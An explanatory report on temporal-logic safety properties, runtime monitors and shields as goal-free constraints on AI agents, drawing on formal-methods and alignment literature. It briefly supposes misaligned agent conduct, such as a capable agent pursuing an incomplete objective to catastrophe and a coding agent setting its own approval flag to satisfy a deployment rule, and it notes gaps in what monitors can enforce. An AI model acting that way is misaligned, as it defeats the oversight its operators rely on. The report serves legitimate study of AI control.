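# Temporal-logic safety properties and runtime shields as constraints without goals

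## What would it mean to constrain an AI system without giving it a goal?

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant work from a customer's email account. If the company tells the assistant to keep the customer happy, the assistant has a goal that it can pursue through whatever emails, refunds or flattery work, and the customer could nearly always be happier. The company could instead tell the assistant never to send anything after the customer revokes its access. This is a constraint without a goal. It only prohibits a sequence of events, so an assistant that does nothing complies with it.

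Computer scientists have studied prohibitions of this sort since the 1970s. They call such a rule a safety property and often write it in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. A component called a shield can enforce the rule while the system runs by blocking or replacing actions that could lead to a violation. Shields appeal to people who worry about what a capable AI system might do in pursuit of a goal, because a shield limits the system's behaviour without seeming to give it anything further to pursue. Whether it really gives the system no new goal depends on how one defines a goal.

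### Traces and properties

A trace is the sequence of observations and actions that a system and its environment produce, step by step. It may be finite so far, or it may run on forever, which no real system does but which makes the mathematics simpler. At each step certain basic statements are true or false, such as "the customer revokes access" and "the assistant sends a message". Logicians call these atomic propositions, because longer formulas consist of them. Suppose the assistant sends a message, waits, sees the customer revoke access, waits again and then sends another message. Listing the propositions that are true at each of the five steps gives

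{send}, { }, {revoke}, { }, {send}

The fifth step breaks the rule, and no later step can undo this, since an apology does not remove the message from the trace. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the variant that treats time as a single line of steps, the rule is G(revoke → G ¬send). G means "at this step and every later one", → means "if ... then", and ¬ means "not". So whenever the customer revokes access, the assistant must send nothing at that step or any later one.

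Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished rules like this, called safety properties, from their positive counterparts, called liveness properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as the language for reasoning about programs. The framework covers any system that moves in discrete steps, including programs that drive robots.

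One of Pnueli's examples of something that must happen is that an operating system eventually grants every request. No finite trace can show that the system has failed, because however long a user has waited, the grant may come at the next step. Every violation of a safety property, by contrast, appears within finitely many steps, and the formal definition calls that finite trace a bad prefix.

Owicki and Lamport (1982) gave safety and liveness the wording that most people now remember: "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually does happen". The words "bad" and "good" are a little misleading, because they refer only to what the specification's writer chose to forbid or require. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport put it more neutrally, saying that safety concerns what a program is allowed to do and liveness concerns what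 it must eventually do.

In Lamport's 1977 example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and another process takes messages out. The safety property is that the number of messages never falls below 0 or rises above b. A buffer that always stays empty satisfies this property, even though no messages get through. To prove safety, Lamport could include executions where one process runs forever and the other never moves, since they make no difference to safety, but a proof of liveness has to exclude them.

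### Rewards, returns and policies

A safety or liveness property is either true or false of a trace, whereas a customer's happiness comes in degrees. Describing an assistant that makes a customer as happy as it can therefore requires numbers, which usually come from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for what it does.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the set-up with a drone that delivers packages on a grid where some cells contain buildings. The program that flies the drone is the agent. At each step it observes the current state (here, the drone's cell) and chooses an action: north, east, south or west. The environment then produces a new state and a number, the reward. Because wind makes the result uncertain, going north from one cell near a building takes the drone to the cell above with probability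 p and into the building with probability 1 − p. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. What makes one policy better than another is the return, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

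r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + ...

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events such as wind. In this report, an agent's objective is its expected return unless stated otherwise.

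In the drone experiments, the agent earned a reward for reaching its target and received a small penalty for each step and a separate penalty for a collision. Safety and speed were part of the same sum, so the benefit of a shorter route could outweigh a small chance of a crash. Könighofer and colleagues report that in one of the two simulated grids, the agent without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest path, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. This is a toy example, and a heavier collision penalty might have changed the route. But choosing the penalty means deciding how many deliveries would make up for a crash, and a designer who wants no crashes at all may not want to make that trade-off.

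An assistant built on a language model fits the same loop with a more complicated state. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of any design as a system that updates an internal state with each observation and then picks an action based on that state. For a language model, the internal state includes the conversation so far. The reward is harder to identify. Developers commonly train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then use its scores as rewards to fine-tune the assistant, as described in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous language-model systems. Training therefore pushes these scores up, but whether the finished assistant pursues high scores, or pursues anything in a stable way, is a separate question. That question is less acute for the drone.

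### Why alignment researchers want constraints apart from objectives

A long-standing worry in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, is that nobody can write down a complete objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this worry as a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. Such objectives are useful because a designer can, for example, reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the designer's true preferences are too complex to state, so the agent works from an approximation. Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises almost any fixed approximation causes a catastrophe, and the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to rule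 this out. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, if a very capable coding agent at an electricity provider does nothing, people keep running the grid as they do today.

How much this proves about real systems depends on how closely they match the model's conditions. In the model, the agent knows its environment and optimises perfectly, and nearly all outcomes are worthless to the designer. Still, the argument explains why a prohibition looks appealing. If the trouble comes from competent pursuit of an incomplete objective, a rule that a machine can satisfy by doing nothing seems safe.

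The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, calls this hope the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means "concerning what is permitted or obligatory"). According to *Safety First*, a compilation of his remarks that he did not review, it may be possible to specify the absence of a catastrophe without first specifying everything that people value. He gives the example of someone who understands nothing about music but can still be confident that a concert will not damage people's hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. This comparison makes the hypothesis look somewhat stronger than it is, because loudness can be measured and has a well-studied threshold, while catastrophe in general has neither a measure nor a threshold. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes a related point about limits on an agent's actions. Their great strength is that they hold whatever the model concludes,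 but in an open-ended environment it is difficult to anticipate every class of action that they should restrict.

Other researchers want the separation for different reasons. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for training systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value the acts might produce. One of his reasons is that a system that sets out to commit mass murder is far more likely to be badly misaligned than to have worked out correctly that this maximises expected value, so a rule that ignores the calculation will usually be right. Jahn and colleagues object to folding goals and norms into a single policy, which they call flattening. An AI therapist, for example, has to help its patient and also keep confidences, and if one opaque function settles both matters, nobody can see which consideration prevailed or contest the result. They propose separate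 modules, one to work out which kinds of action are permissible, one to pursue the goal within those limits, and a guard to enforce them. So far the evidence for their design consists of worked scenarios and two proof-of-concept implementations.

### Four things that "goal-free" can mean

All of these authors want a limit on behaviour that is not itself another goal. That can mean at least four different things, and a constraint might satisfy one but not another.

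1. The constraint never requires the system to bring anything about. Anthropic, in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, describes its "hard constraints" in this way. They are restrictions on what Claude itself does and not broader goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the constraints do not direct it to prevent such attacks. The company accepts an uncomfortable consequence: Claude should not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop someone else's attack. In return, Claude can always comply with every hard constraint at once, because refusal, the null action, breaks none of them. These constraints rely on the model's training and judgement and do not come as formulas, so they illustrate the idea without showing that temporal logic captures it. And grammar is a poor guide here. "Never leave the customer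 unhappy" is a prohibition too.

2. Enforcing the constraint does not involve choosing actions by their forecast consequences. For the email rule this seems easy enough. A program can record whether the customer has revoked access and refuse every later command to send, with no thought for what the message would have achieved. The drone is a harder case. To keep it out of a building, the enforcing program needs to know where the wind may carry it next, and perhaps several steps after that. Könighofer and colleagues state openly that a shield uses a model of the world to analyse the consequences of an action across all possible futures. Someone who thinks of goal-directed behaviour as the selection of actions for where they lead will want to know how this differs.

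3. The constraint assigns no score to outcomes. A safety property divides traces into those it allows and those it forbids, and it ranks nothing within either group. An assistant that delights the customer and one that ignores every message do equally well by the revocation rule, provided that neither sends anything afterwards. On the other hand, nothing stops a designer from writing 0 for every allowed trace and −1 for every forbidden one, and then it looks like a score after all. Dalrymple's own formulation of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, as *Safety First* quotes it, already uses numbers: it measures safety by features of a trajectory that take values from minus infinity up to 0, and the closer to 0 the better. The difference between a constraint and a reward may therefore be a deep one, or it may be mostly a matter of notation.

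4. The constraint leaves the agent's own objective as it was. This claim concerns the combined system, of which the rule is only a part. Könighofer and colleagues count it as an advantage that the safety specification is independent of what the agent is learning to do, so that engineers can treat safety and performance separately. The drone behind a shield still earns its reward for quick deliveries. For anyone who shares the worry of Marklund and colleagues, however, the same independence is also a reason for unease. If the objective was dangerous before, it is still there, and a capable agent may go on pursuing it through every action that the constraint has left open.

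## When is a temporal-logic formula a safety property, and what can a monitor enforce?

A rule that looks like a pure prohibition can still require the agent to achieve something. Suppose a software company lets a coding agent release code to customers under the rule "no deployment until approval". LTL has two operators that both translate as "until". An agent that waits forever for approval obeys the rule under one operator but breaks it under the other, where it can comply only if approval comes. To tell such rules apart, we need exact definitions of the operators, safety and liveness.

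### The operators of linear temporal logic

Write a trace as a₀a₁a₂..., where aᵢ is the set of atomic propositions that are true at step i. An LTL formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at step 0. An atomic proposition p is true at step i if aᵢ contains p, and "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. The temporal operators depend on later steps. At step i:

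- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at step i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at step i or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at step i and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at some step k, which may be i itself or a later step, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true if φ U ψ is true or G φ is true.

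X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for "not F not φ".

Take the email assistant again, this time on an infinite trace in which it stays silent after its second message:

{send}, {revoke}, { }, {send}, { }, { }, ...

At step 0, X revoke is true, and so is send U revoke, because the assistant is sending at step 0, the only step before the revocation. G ¬send is false at steps 0 to 3 and true from step 4 onwards. The trace therefore violates the rule G(revoke → G ¬send), because at step 1 "revoke" is true and G ¬send is false.

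Operators can be nested, and their order matters. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, while FG p means that p is true at every step from some point on.

### Bad prefixes, safety and liveness

Let Σ be the set of all possible steps, Σ* the set of finite traces and Σ^ω the set of infinite ones. A property P is a set of infinite traces, and each formula defines the property that contains exactly the traces satisfying it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, handle programs that stop by repeating the final state forever, so that every run counts as infinite. The definitions are then short:

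- A finite trace u is a bad prefix for P if, for every infinite continuation v, the trace uv lies outside P.
- P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P begins with a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace u has some infinite continuation v such that uv lies in P.

A liveness property has no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider point out that their definition of safety requires only that the bad thing happen at an identifiable point. The good thing in a liveness property does not have to happen at an identifiable point. For example, "This process makes progress infinitely often" is a liveness property, but no single moment fulfils it.

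They also argue that nobody could define liveness more loosely without losing its meaning. If some finite trace had no acceptable continuation, that trace would be a bad thing, and the property would be partly a safety property. They admit that nobody can prove a definition of liveness correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" were never precise.

Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, a set of lecture slides, sorts the common patterns:

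| Formula | Meaning | Class |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is always true | safety |
| X p | p is true at the next step | safety |
| G(p → X q) | q follows every p one step later | safety |
| p W q | p stays true until q, if q ever comes | safety |
| F p | p is true at some point | liveness |
| GF p | p is true infinitely often | liveness |
| G(p → F q) | q follows every p sooner or later | liveness |
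| p U q | p stays true until q, and q does come | neither |

X p requires something to happen, but it is a safety property because the first two steps of a trace determine whether it holds. G(p → X q) is also a safety property. It sets a deadline of one step, and the next section discusses whether a deadline amounts to a goal. The property that forbids every trace is a safety property too, since even the empty trace is a bad prefix for it. A safety property can therefore be impossible to satisfy. The property that allows every trace is the only one that is both a safety property and a liveness property.

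Alpern and Schneider note that combining two safety properties with "and" or "or" gives another safety property, which is convenient for a designer who wants to add rules one by one. Combining two liveness properties with "and" may not give a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, only a happens" and "from some point on, only b happens" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both.

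### Every property is part safety and part liveness

The main theorem of *Defining Liveness* is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove it with topology, which studies closeness without needing a measure of distance. In their proof, two traces are close if they agree for a long time from the start. Each basic neighbourhood is the set of all infinite traces that begin with a given finite sequence.

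In this topology, the safety properties are exactly the closed sets. A trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and every trace with that prefix also violates the property. The liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, which have at least one member in every neighbourhood, because any finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies the property.

The proof is short, especially in the version that Manolios and Trefler (2003) give in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*. For any property P, let cl(P), the closure of P, contain each infinite trace whose every finite beginning can be continued to a trace in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Then let L contain every trace in P and every trace outside cl(P). The two sets overlap exactly in P:

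cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ not-cl(P)) = P ∪ ∅ = P

L is a liveness property because every finite trace u has a continuation in L. If u has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise, u is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside cl(P) and hence in L.

This gives a test for whether a rule requires anything to happen eventually. If P is a safety property, cl(P) equals P, so L contains every trace and requires nothing. Otherwise, L excludes the traces that violate P without reaching a bad prefix.

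The test depends on using this particular split. Alpern and Schneider also prove that, if the system has at least two states, every property P is the intersection of two liveness properties. They pick two states, a and b. One liveness property allows every trace in P plus every trace that eventually stays in a forever, and the other does the same for b. No trace can stay in both forever, so the intersection is P. Even "never send" can therefore be written as two liveness requirements, and that form is not evidence that it contains a goal.

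### No deployment until approval

The two readings of the company's rule are

¬deploy W approve

¬deploy U approve

They disagree only about traces in which the agent never deploys and nobody ever approves. The weak version allows such traces and the strong version forbids them. Yet no finite part of such a trace is a bad prefix for the strong version, because the approval could come at the next step. As Tripakis shows for the general case, the strong version is the weak version plus a liveness requirement:

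¬deploy U approve = (¬deploy W approve) ∧ F approve

The same split can be done mechanically. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces and accept a trace if they pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the strong version needs two states, "waiting" and "approved". It starts in "waiting" and stays there while there is neither approval nor deployment. Approval moves it to "approved", where it stays forever. If deployment comes before approval, the machine has no move and rejects the trace. Only "approved" is an accepting state, so the machine also rejects any trace that keeps it waiting forever.

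To extract the safety part, Alpern and Schneider delete every state from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, then make all the remaining states accepting. Here they would delete nothing, and only "waiting" would change, becoming an accepting state. This produces the automaton for the weak version, so a prohibition and a prohibition with a goal attached differ only in whether it is acceptable to stay in "waiting" forever.

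Their recipe for the liveness part gives "eventually approve or deploy", which is slightly weaker than "eventually approve". Combining either formula with the weak version gives the strong version, because the weak version already rules out deploying before approval.

The difference matters when a planner is searching for a way to make the formula true. Under the weak version, the planner can leave an unapproved release alone, but under the strong version it has to find a course of action that ends in approval. It might write better code, but it might also pester the reviewer, or set the approval flag itself if it has the permissions. The formula does not distinguish between these, because "approve" is only true or false at each step. The English word "until" can mean either version, so someone writing a specification can easily choose the strong operator without meaning to require approval.

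### How a formula becomes a monitor

For the email rule G(revoke → G ¬send), a monitor needs three states:

| Current state | What happens in the step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | no revocation, whether or not the assistant sends | Open |
| Open | revocation without sending | Revoked |
| Open | revocation and sending together | Violated |
| Revoked | no sending | Revoked |
| Revoked | sending | Violated |
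| Violated | anything | Violated |

The third line is there because G includes the present step. On the trace send, revoke, idle, send, the monitor goes through these states:

Open –{send}→ Open –{revoke}→ Revoked –{ }→ Revoked –{send}→ Violated

The four steps together are a bad prefix. The first three are not, because the assistant could still obey the rule by staying silent from then on, and no shorter beginning is bad either. The four-step trace is therefore the minimal bad prefix. Every extension of it is also bad, so the monitor never leaves "Violated". The monitor only has to track whether the customer has revoked access and whether the assistant has broken the rule.

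One can build this monitor by hand, but longer formulas need a general method. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give one that works for any LTL formula φ:

1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton, and translate its negation ¬φ into another.
2. In each automaton, check for every state whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there. Call the state live if it could.
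3. Make both automata deterministic. A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves at a step, so the deterministic machine keeps track of the whole set of states that it could be in.
4. Run the two machines side by side, and merge any states that can never lead to different outputs.

If the machine for φ has no live state left after a finite trace, no continuation can satisfy φ, and the trace is a bad prefix. If the machine for ¬φ has no live state left, no continuation can violate φ, and the trace is what Kupferman and Vardi call a good prefix. Otherwise, φ can still be either satisfied or violated.

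### Three verdicts

The monitor gives one of three verdicts: "false" after a bad prefix, "true" after a good prefix and "inconclusive" otherwise. Bauer and colleagues argue that two verdicts would mislead people, because the monitor would have to classify an unfinished trace as a success or a failure. In their example, a C++ program must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising, a requirement written ¬spawn U init. The monitor outputs "inconclusive" until one of these events happens. It then outputs "true" and can switch off if initialisation finished first, or "false" if a thread started first.

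On the email rule, the monitor can never output "true" to certify compliance, because however long the assistant has behaved, the customer could still revoke access and the assistant could send a message afterwards. The monitor raises an alarm if the assistant breaks the rule and otherwise stays silent.

The deployment rule has a good prefix, because nothing can break it after approval. The strong and weak versions produce the same monitor, which gives "true" at approval, "false" at an unapproved deployment and "inconclusive" until one of these happens. The monitor therefore cannot detect the strong operator's extra requirement. If a company only monitors its agent, the choice of operator does not matter. But using the strong version in a planner or to train the agent can give the agent a goal that no test of the monitor would have revealed.

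For some formulas, monitoring achieves nothing. After any finite trace, GF p could still turn out true or false, so its monitor has a single state that outputs "inconclusive" forever. Bauer and colleagues found 97 usable LTL formulas in a published collection of specifications that engineers had written for real systems, and 43 of them had this single-state monitor. Many requirements that engineers care about, such as "every request eventually gets a response", are like this.

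Properties other than safety properties can also be worth monitoring. Bauer and colleagues prove that some properties without this problem are neither safety properties nor their mirror image, co-safety properties, in which every satisfying trace has a good prefix. One of their examples is ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. Whenever the verdict is still open, a step where r holds makes it "true", and a step where none of p, q and r holds makes it "false".

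If a monitor for a safety property never raises an alarm over an infinite run, the run satisfies the property, because every violation has a bad prefix. The formula above gives no such guarantee. A trace of only p satisfies it and a trace of only q violates it, but the monitor outputs "inconclusive" throughout both. No one observes an infinite run, but the result supports the usual intuition that a long time without an alarm from a safety monitor is a good sign.

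### Recognising safe formulas, and what a monitor costs

An engineer can recognize some safety properties from their formulas, without working through traces. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi 2010, the full version of a 2001 article) describes a simple sufficient condition. The engineer first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to atomic propositions. If the result has no temporal operators other than X, G and W, it is a safety property and is called syntactically safe. (The paper itself uses X and an operator called V, from which one can define G and W.) The email rule becomes G(¬revoke ∨ G ¬send), which passes. The weak deployment rule also passes, but the strong one fails because it contains U.

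A formula can fail this check and still be a safety property. G(p ∨ F false) contains F, but "eventually false" can never come true, so the formula means the same as G p. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in memory polynomial in the formula's length. A rule that people are supposed to read and trust should probably stay within the simple syntax anyway.

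The automaton's size may also be an obstacle. Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton recognising all the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n may need doubly exponentially many states in n. Their upper bound is 2^(2^O(n)), and their lower bound is 2^(2^Ω(√n)).

The lower bound comes from formulas whose automata need many states. For example, a trace may contain many k-bit words, then a marker, then one more word, with a rule that depends on whether the last word has appeared before. At the marker, the automaton's state must record which of the 2^k possible words have appeared, and there are 2^(2^k) possible sets of them. With k = 5, that is 2³², or about 4.3 billion states. The formula for such a rule is roughly k² long, which is why the bound contains a square root. Bauer and colleagues cite the bound without the root, but the proof supports only the version with it.

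In practice the monitors are usually small. Bauer and colleagues found that, for the 54 monitorable formulas in their collection, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Formulas written to constrain a general-purpose agent may be harder, but rules that a person can understand seldom require a monitor to store sets of sets.

Kupferman and Vardi also offer a smaller automaton, whose size is only singly exponential for syntactically safe formulas. It detects every violation eventually, but it may miss the earliest bad prefix. Their example is G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), which is equivalent to G p because q cannot be both true and false at the next step. When p fails, the violation is already certain, but the smaller automaton detects it only one step later. This delay is acceptable for finding bugs in a design, but not for blocking an action such as sending a message,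 which will already have happened.

### From watching to enforcing

A monitor can enforce a property when it checks the agent's actions before they take effect and can block them. When the assistant proposes to send a message, the monitor computes which state sending it would lead to and blocks the message if that state is "Violated".

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, argued that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run of a program and can do nothing but stop it. Suppose a trace breaks the rule. The mechanism must stop the program at some finite point, based only on the trace so far, so it would also stop every other run that begins the same way. If one of those runs would have obeyed the rule, the mechanism has stopped it wrongly. To avoid this, the mechanism must stop the program only where no continuation would obey the rule, which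 makes the trace up to that point a bad prefix. Every trace that breaks the rule must therefore have a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

A mechanism that works by stopping programs therefore cannot enforce "every request eventually gets a response", because there is never a moment at which stopping the program is justified. The section on language-model agents that call tools discusses the same question, which came up again for those agents in 2026.

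But stopping the whole program is a crude remedy. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer (a different Bauer) and Walker studied monitors with more powers. An edit automaton can end the program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program never attempted. These powers let it enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

The rule that every order an agent places must eventually be followed by a payment, G(order → F pay), is a liveness property, so no finite trace violates it. But a monitor can enforce it by holding each order back until the agent pays and then releasing the two together. If the agent never pays, the supplier never receives an order, so the trace that reaches the outside world satisfies the rule whatever the agent does.

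If the monitor can hold actions back indefinitely, this method works for a large class of rules called infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable on their own. An endless series of paid orders qualifies because the books balance infinitely many times. The class contains all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

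How much this helps depends on whether the agent can continue while the monitor holds its actions. It usually cannot if it needs a reply. For example, the agent may need to know whether a supplier has the goods in stock before it pays, but the supplier cannot confirm an order it has not received. To let the agent continue, the monitor would have to simulate the supplier. A monitor therefore cannot realistically delay actions indefinitely for an agent whose work consists mostly of exchanges with other people and systems.

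A monitor that can insert actions could also enforce the payment rule by releasing each order at once and making the payment itself if the agent did not. It would then be spending the company's money to make a formula true, which is a much more active role than blocking a message. It is no longer obvious that such a monitor only constrains the agent. Suppressing actions looks safer in this respect, although a shield that replaces a forbidden action also has to supply another action.

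### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

Schneider showed that every property a stopping monitor can enforce is a safety property. The converse fails because some events are beyond the monitor's control. For example, G ¬revoke, "the customer never revokes access", is a safety property, and its monitor is trivial. But the monitor can block only the assistant's actions, so it can only record the customer's revocation.

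Basin et al. (2012) therefore refine Schneider's setting by separating the actions that an enforcement mechanism can control from those it can only observe. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for enforceability in this setting, using a generalised notion of safety. For example, a monitor can observe the passing of time but cannot prevent it, which matters for enforcing deadlines.

Whether a rule is enforceable often depends on who controls which event. In G(revoke → G ¬send), the prohibition starts when the customer revokes access, but only the assistant can break it, and a monitor can block the assistant. Reversing the order gives G(send → G ¬revoke), "once the assistant has sent something, the customer never revokes access". This is also a safety property, but the customer completes the violation by revoking access.

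A monitor could still guarantee the reversed rule by blocking every message the assistant tries to send. But it would also block runs that the rule allows, namely those in which the assistant sends a message and the customer is content. Enforcement in the strict sense means preventing all violations and leaving acceptable behaviour alone, and no monitor can do both for this rule. A designer who cares more about preventing violations may accept the extra blocking. The monitor then has to block some actions before they have violated the rule, based on what other parties might do afterwards, so it needs some account of what those parties can do.

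### Rules that compare several traces

Some of the rules that people most want to impose on an AI system are not properties of traces. Suppose an assistant has read a confidential file about a merger, and the rule is that its messages to outsiders must not reveal what the file contains. It writes to a journalist, "I'd wait until Thursday." We can't tell from the trace alone whether this breaks the rule. The message reveals nothing if the assistant would have written the same words whatever the file contained, but it reveals the merger if the assistant would have written "no need to wait" had there been no merger.

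The violation lies in the difference between two traces, each of which might be harmless by itself. A property is a set of traces, so it accepts or rejects each trace without regard to the others and cannot express this rule. Clarkson and Schneider later called requirements on a system's whole set of traces hyperproperties. Rules about information flow are the standard example. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another, because no single slow run violates it. A third is the requirement that an assistant treat two customers alike if they differ only in their names.

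A monitor that watches one run cannot enforce such a rule exactly. A designer can replace it with a stricter safety property, such as G(read → G ¬send), which says that the assistant sends nothing after reading the confidential file. A monitor with three states can enforce this property, and it prevents leaks through messages. But it also blocks messages unrelated to the file, such as one confirming a lunch appointment. How much useful work the stricter rule prevents depends on how often the assistant needs both to read confidential files and to write to people, which for many office assistants would be most of the day.

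## Can a safety property demand that something be achieved?

The previous section classified G(p → X q) as a safety property, although it sets a deadline of one step. Properties with longer deadlines are also safety properties, so a designer can write almost any goal as a safety property by giving it a deadline.

### A production target

Suppose an AI system runs a production line, and its owner wants 100 units within the first 1,000 steps. Let "done" be true at a step if the line has made at least 100 units by the end of it. Steps count from 0, so the thousandth is step 999, and the rule is

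X⁹⁹⁹ done

where X⁹⁹⁹ stands for 999 X's in a row. A trace that breaks this rule has fewer than 100 units in its first 1,000 steps. Nothing that happens later can change those steps, so they form a bad prefix. Every trace outside the property has such a prefix, which makes the rule a safety property. If the line makes at most one unit per step, a monitor for it needs fewer than 100,000 states, because it only has to count units and steps.

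The argument works for any meaning of "done", such as "the company has bought its largest competitor" or "the senator has changed her vote", as long as the trace shows by a fixed step whether it has happened. The definition from the 1980s does not exclude such cases, and it is still in use, for example in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026). A goal with a fixed deadline is also a co-safety property, since the first 1,000 steps determine whether it was met.

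A safety property cannot express a goal like "make as many units as possible", because that goal ranks traces against each other and a property can only accept or reject them. But the owner can set the target as high as she likes.

With a deadline, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, when step 999 ends with too few units. This is compatible with Alpern and Schneider's remark that a safety property can never require something to happen "sometime", if "sometime" means "at some point, however late".

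In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, Lampson (2020) writes that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. A few lines later he writes that people usually care about getting a result within, say, two seconds, and that this is also a safety property. These claims seem to conflict, since code that does nothing never delivers a result. Whether they do depends on whether the clock is part of the behaviour. If doing nothing means that no further steps occur, the trace ends before the two-second mark and the program never violates the deadline. But as Lampson notes, a specification that includes real time also includes a clock that ticks. The trace then continues while the program idles, and the program misses its deadline. The second case applies to an AI agent at work in the world, because time keeps passing when the agent stops acting.

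### Why sooner is safer than later

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, formalized the clock's role. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is a standard liveness property. "Every request gets a reply within five seconds", called bounded response, behaves much more like a safety property, but whether it is one depends on what we assume about time.

Henzinger's doctoral thesis, *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), gives each step of a trace a time stamp. If a request arrives at time 0 and the next step, at time 6, contains no reply, the rule that a reply must come within five seconds is permanently violated, provided that time never runs backwards. But a trace can also violate the rule without having a bad prefix. This happens when a request arrives at time 0, no reply ever comes, and all the infinitely many later steps are also stamped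 0. After any finite number of these steps, a reply could still arrive at time 0. Bounded response is therefore not a safety property by the ordinary definition.

Henzinger solves this by defining safety relative to a condition C. A rule is a safety property relative to C if every trace that meets C but violates the rule has a finite beginning from which no continuation both meets C and satisfies the rule. If C requires that time never runs backwards and eventually passes every limit, it excludes the trace stuck at time 0, and bounded response becomes a safety property relative to C.

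The requirement that time eventually passes every limit is itself a liveness property, and in Henzinger's analysis it supplies all the liveness in bounded response. This lets engineers state a deadline in the intuitive language of liveness and verify it with the simpler methods for safety. Classifying the deadline as a safety property does not make it less demanding for the agent. Replying within five seconds is a safety requirement, yet it is harder to meet than the requirement to reply eventually, which is not one.

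In LTL, the problem of stalled time arises when steps are events rather than clock ticks. Suppose a coding agent's trace records only its tool calls, and the rule is to fix a bug within ten steps. If the agent stops calling tools before the tenth step, it never violates the rule. The designer has to add clock ticks to the trace so that the deadline arrives even if the agent stops calling tools.

### Planning to meet a deadline

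Deadlines are now a routine part of safety specifications. In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell study a logic that can express time-bounded response and prove that an algorithm can always determine whether one of its formulas is satisfiable. In *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, Heim and Dimitrova build controllers that meet such deadlines.

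They explain the need for deadlines with the front door of an office building. The door must be locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and if there is a fire, it should eventually open. A synthesis program, which constructs a controller automatically from a specification, can satisfy all of this. If a fire breaks out at night, its controller opens the door in the morning. To get the behaviour they want, the designers need a bounded "eventually", which is short for a long formula with X:

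F≤n φ = φ ∨ X φ ∨ XX φ ∨ ... ∨ Xⁿ φ

(They also need to make an exception to the rule about locking the door at night, or no controller could satisfy both rules.)

The synthesis program can expand F≤50 open one step at a time. Either the door opens now, or F≤49 open has to be true at the next step, and so on down to F≤0 open, which is true only if the door opens immediately. If the door does not open then, the program reaches a state marked "unsafe". Heim and Dimitrova replace this chain of formulas with a countdown timer, so that long deadlines do not produce an unmanageable number of cases. The program then searches for a strategy that avoids the unsafe state whatever the environment does. Avoiding that state is the same as opening the door in time, so the program is searching for a plan to reach a goal.

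Safety rules can also combine to determine when a system must act. In another of their examples, the system must not issue a grant at steps 0 to 100, but if a request arrives at step 10, it must issue one within 100 steps. If that request arrives, the system must therefore issue a grant between steps 101 and 110.

### A submarine and a water tank

Goals of this kind also appear in the specifications of shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) tests a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the agent steers a submarine and collects divers. The shield requires the submarine to surface before its oxygen runs out, and forbids it to surface while it has enough oxygen but has not yet collected any divers.

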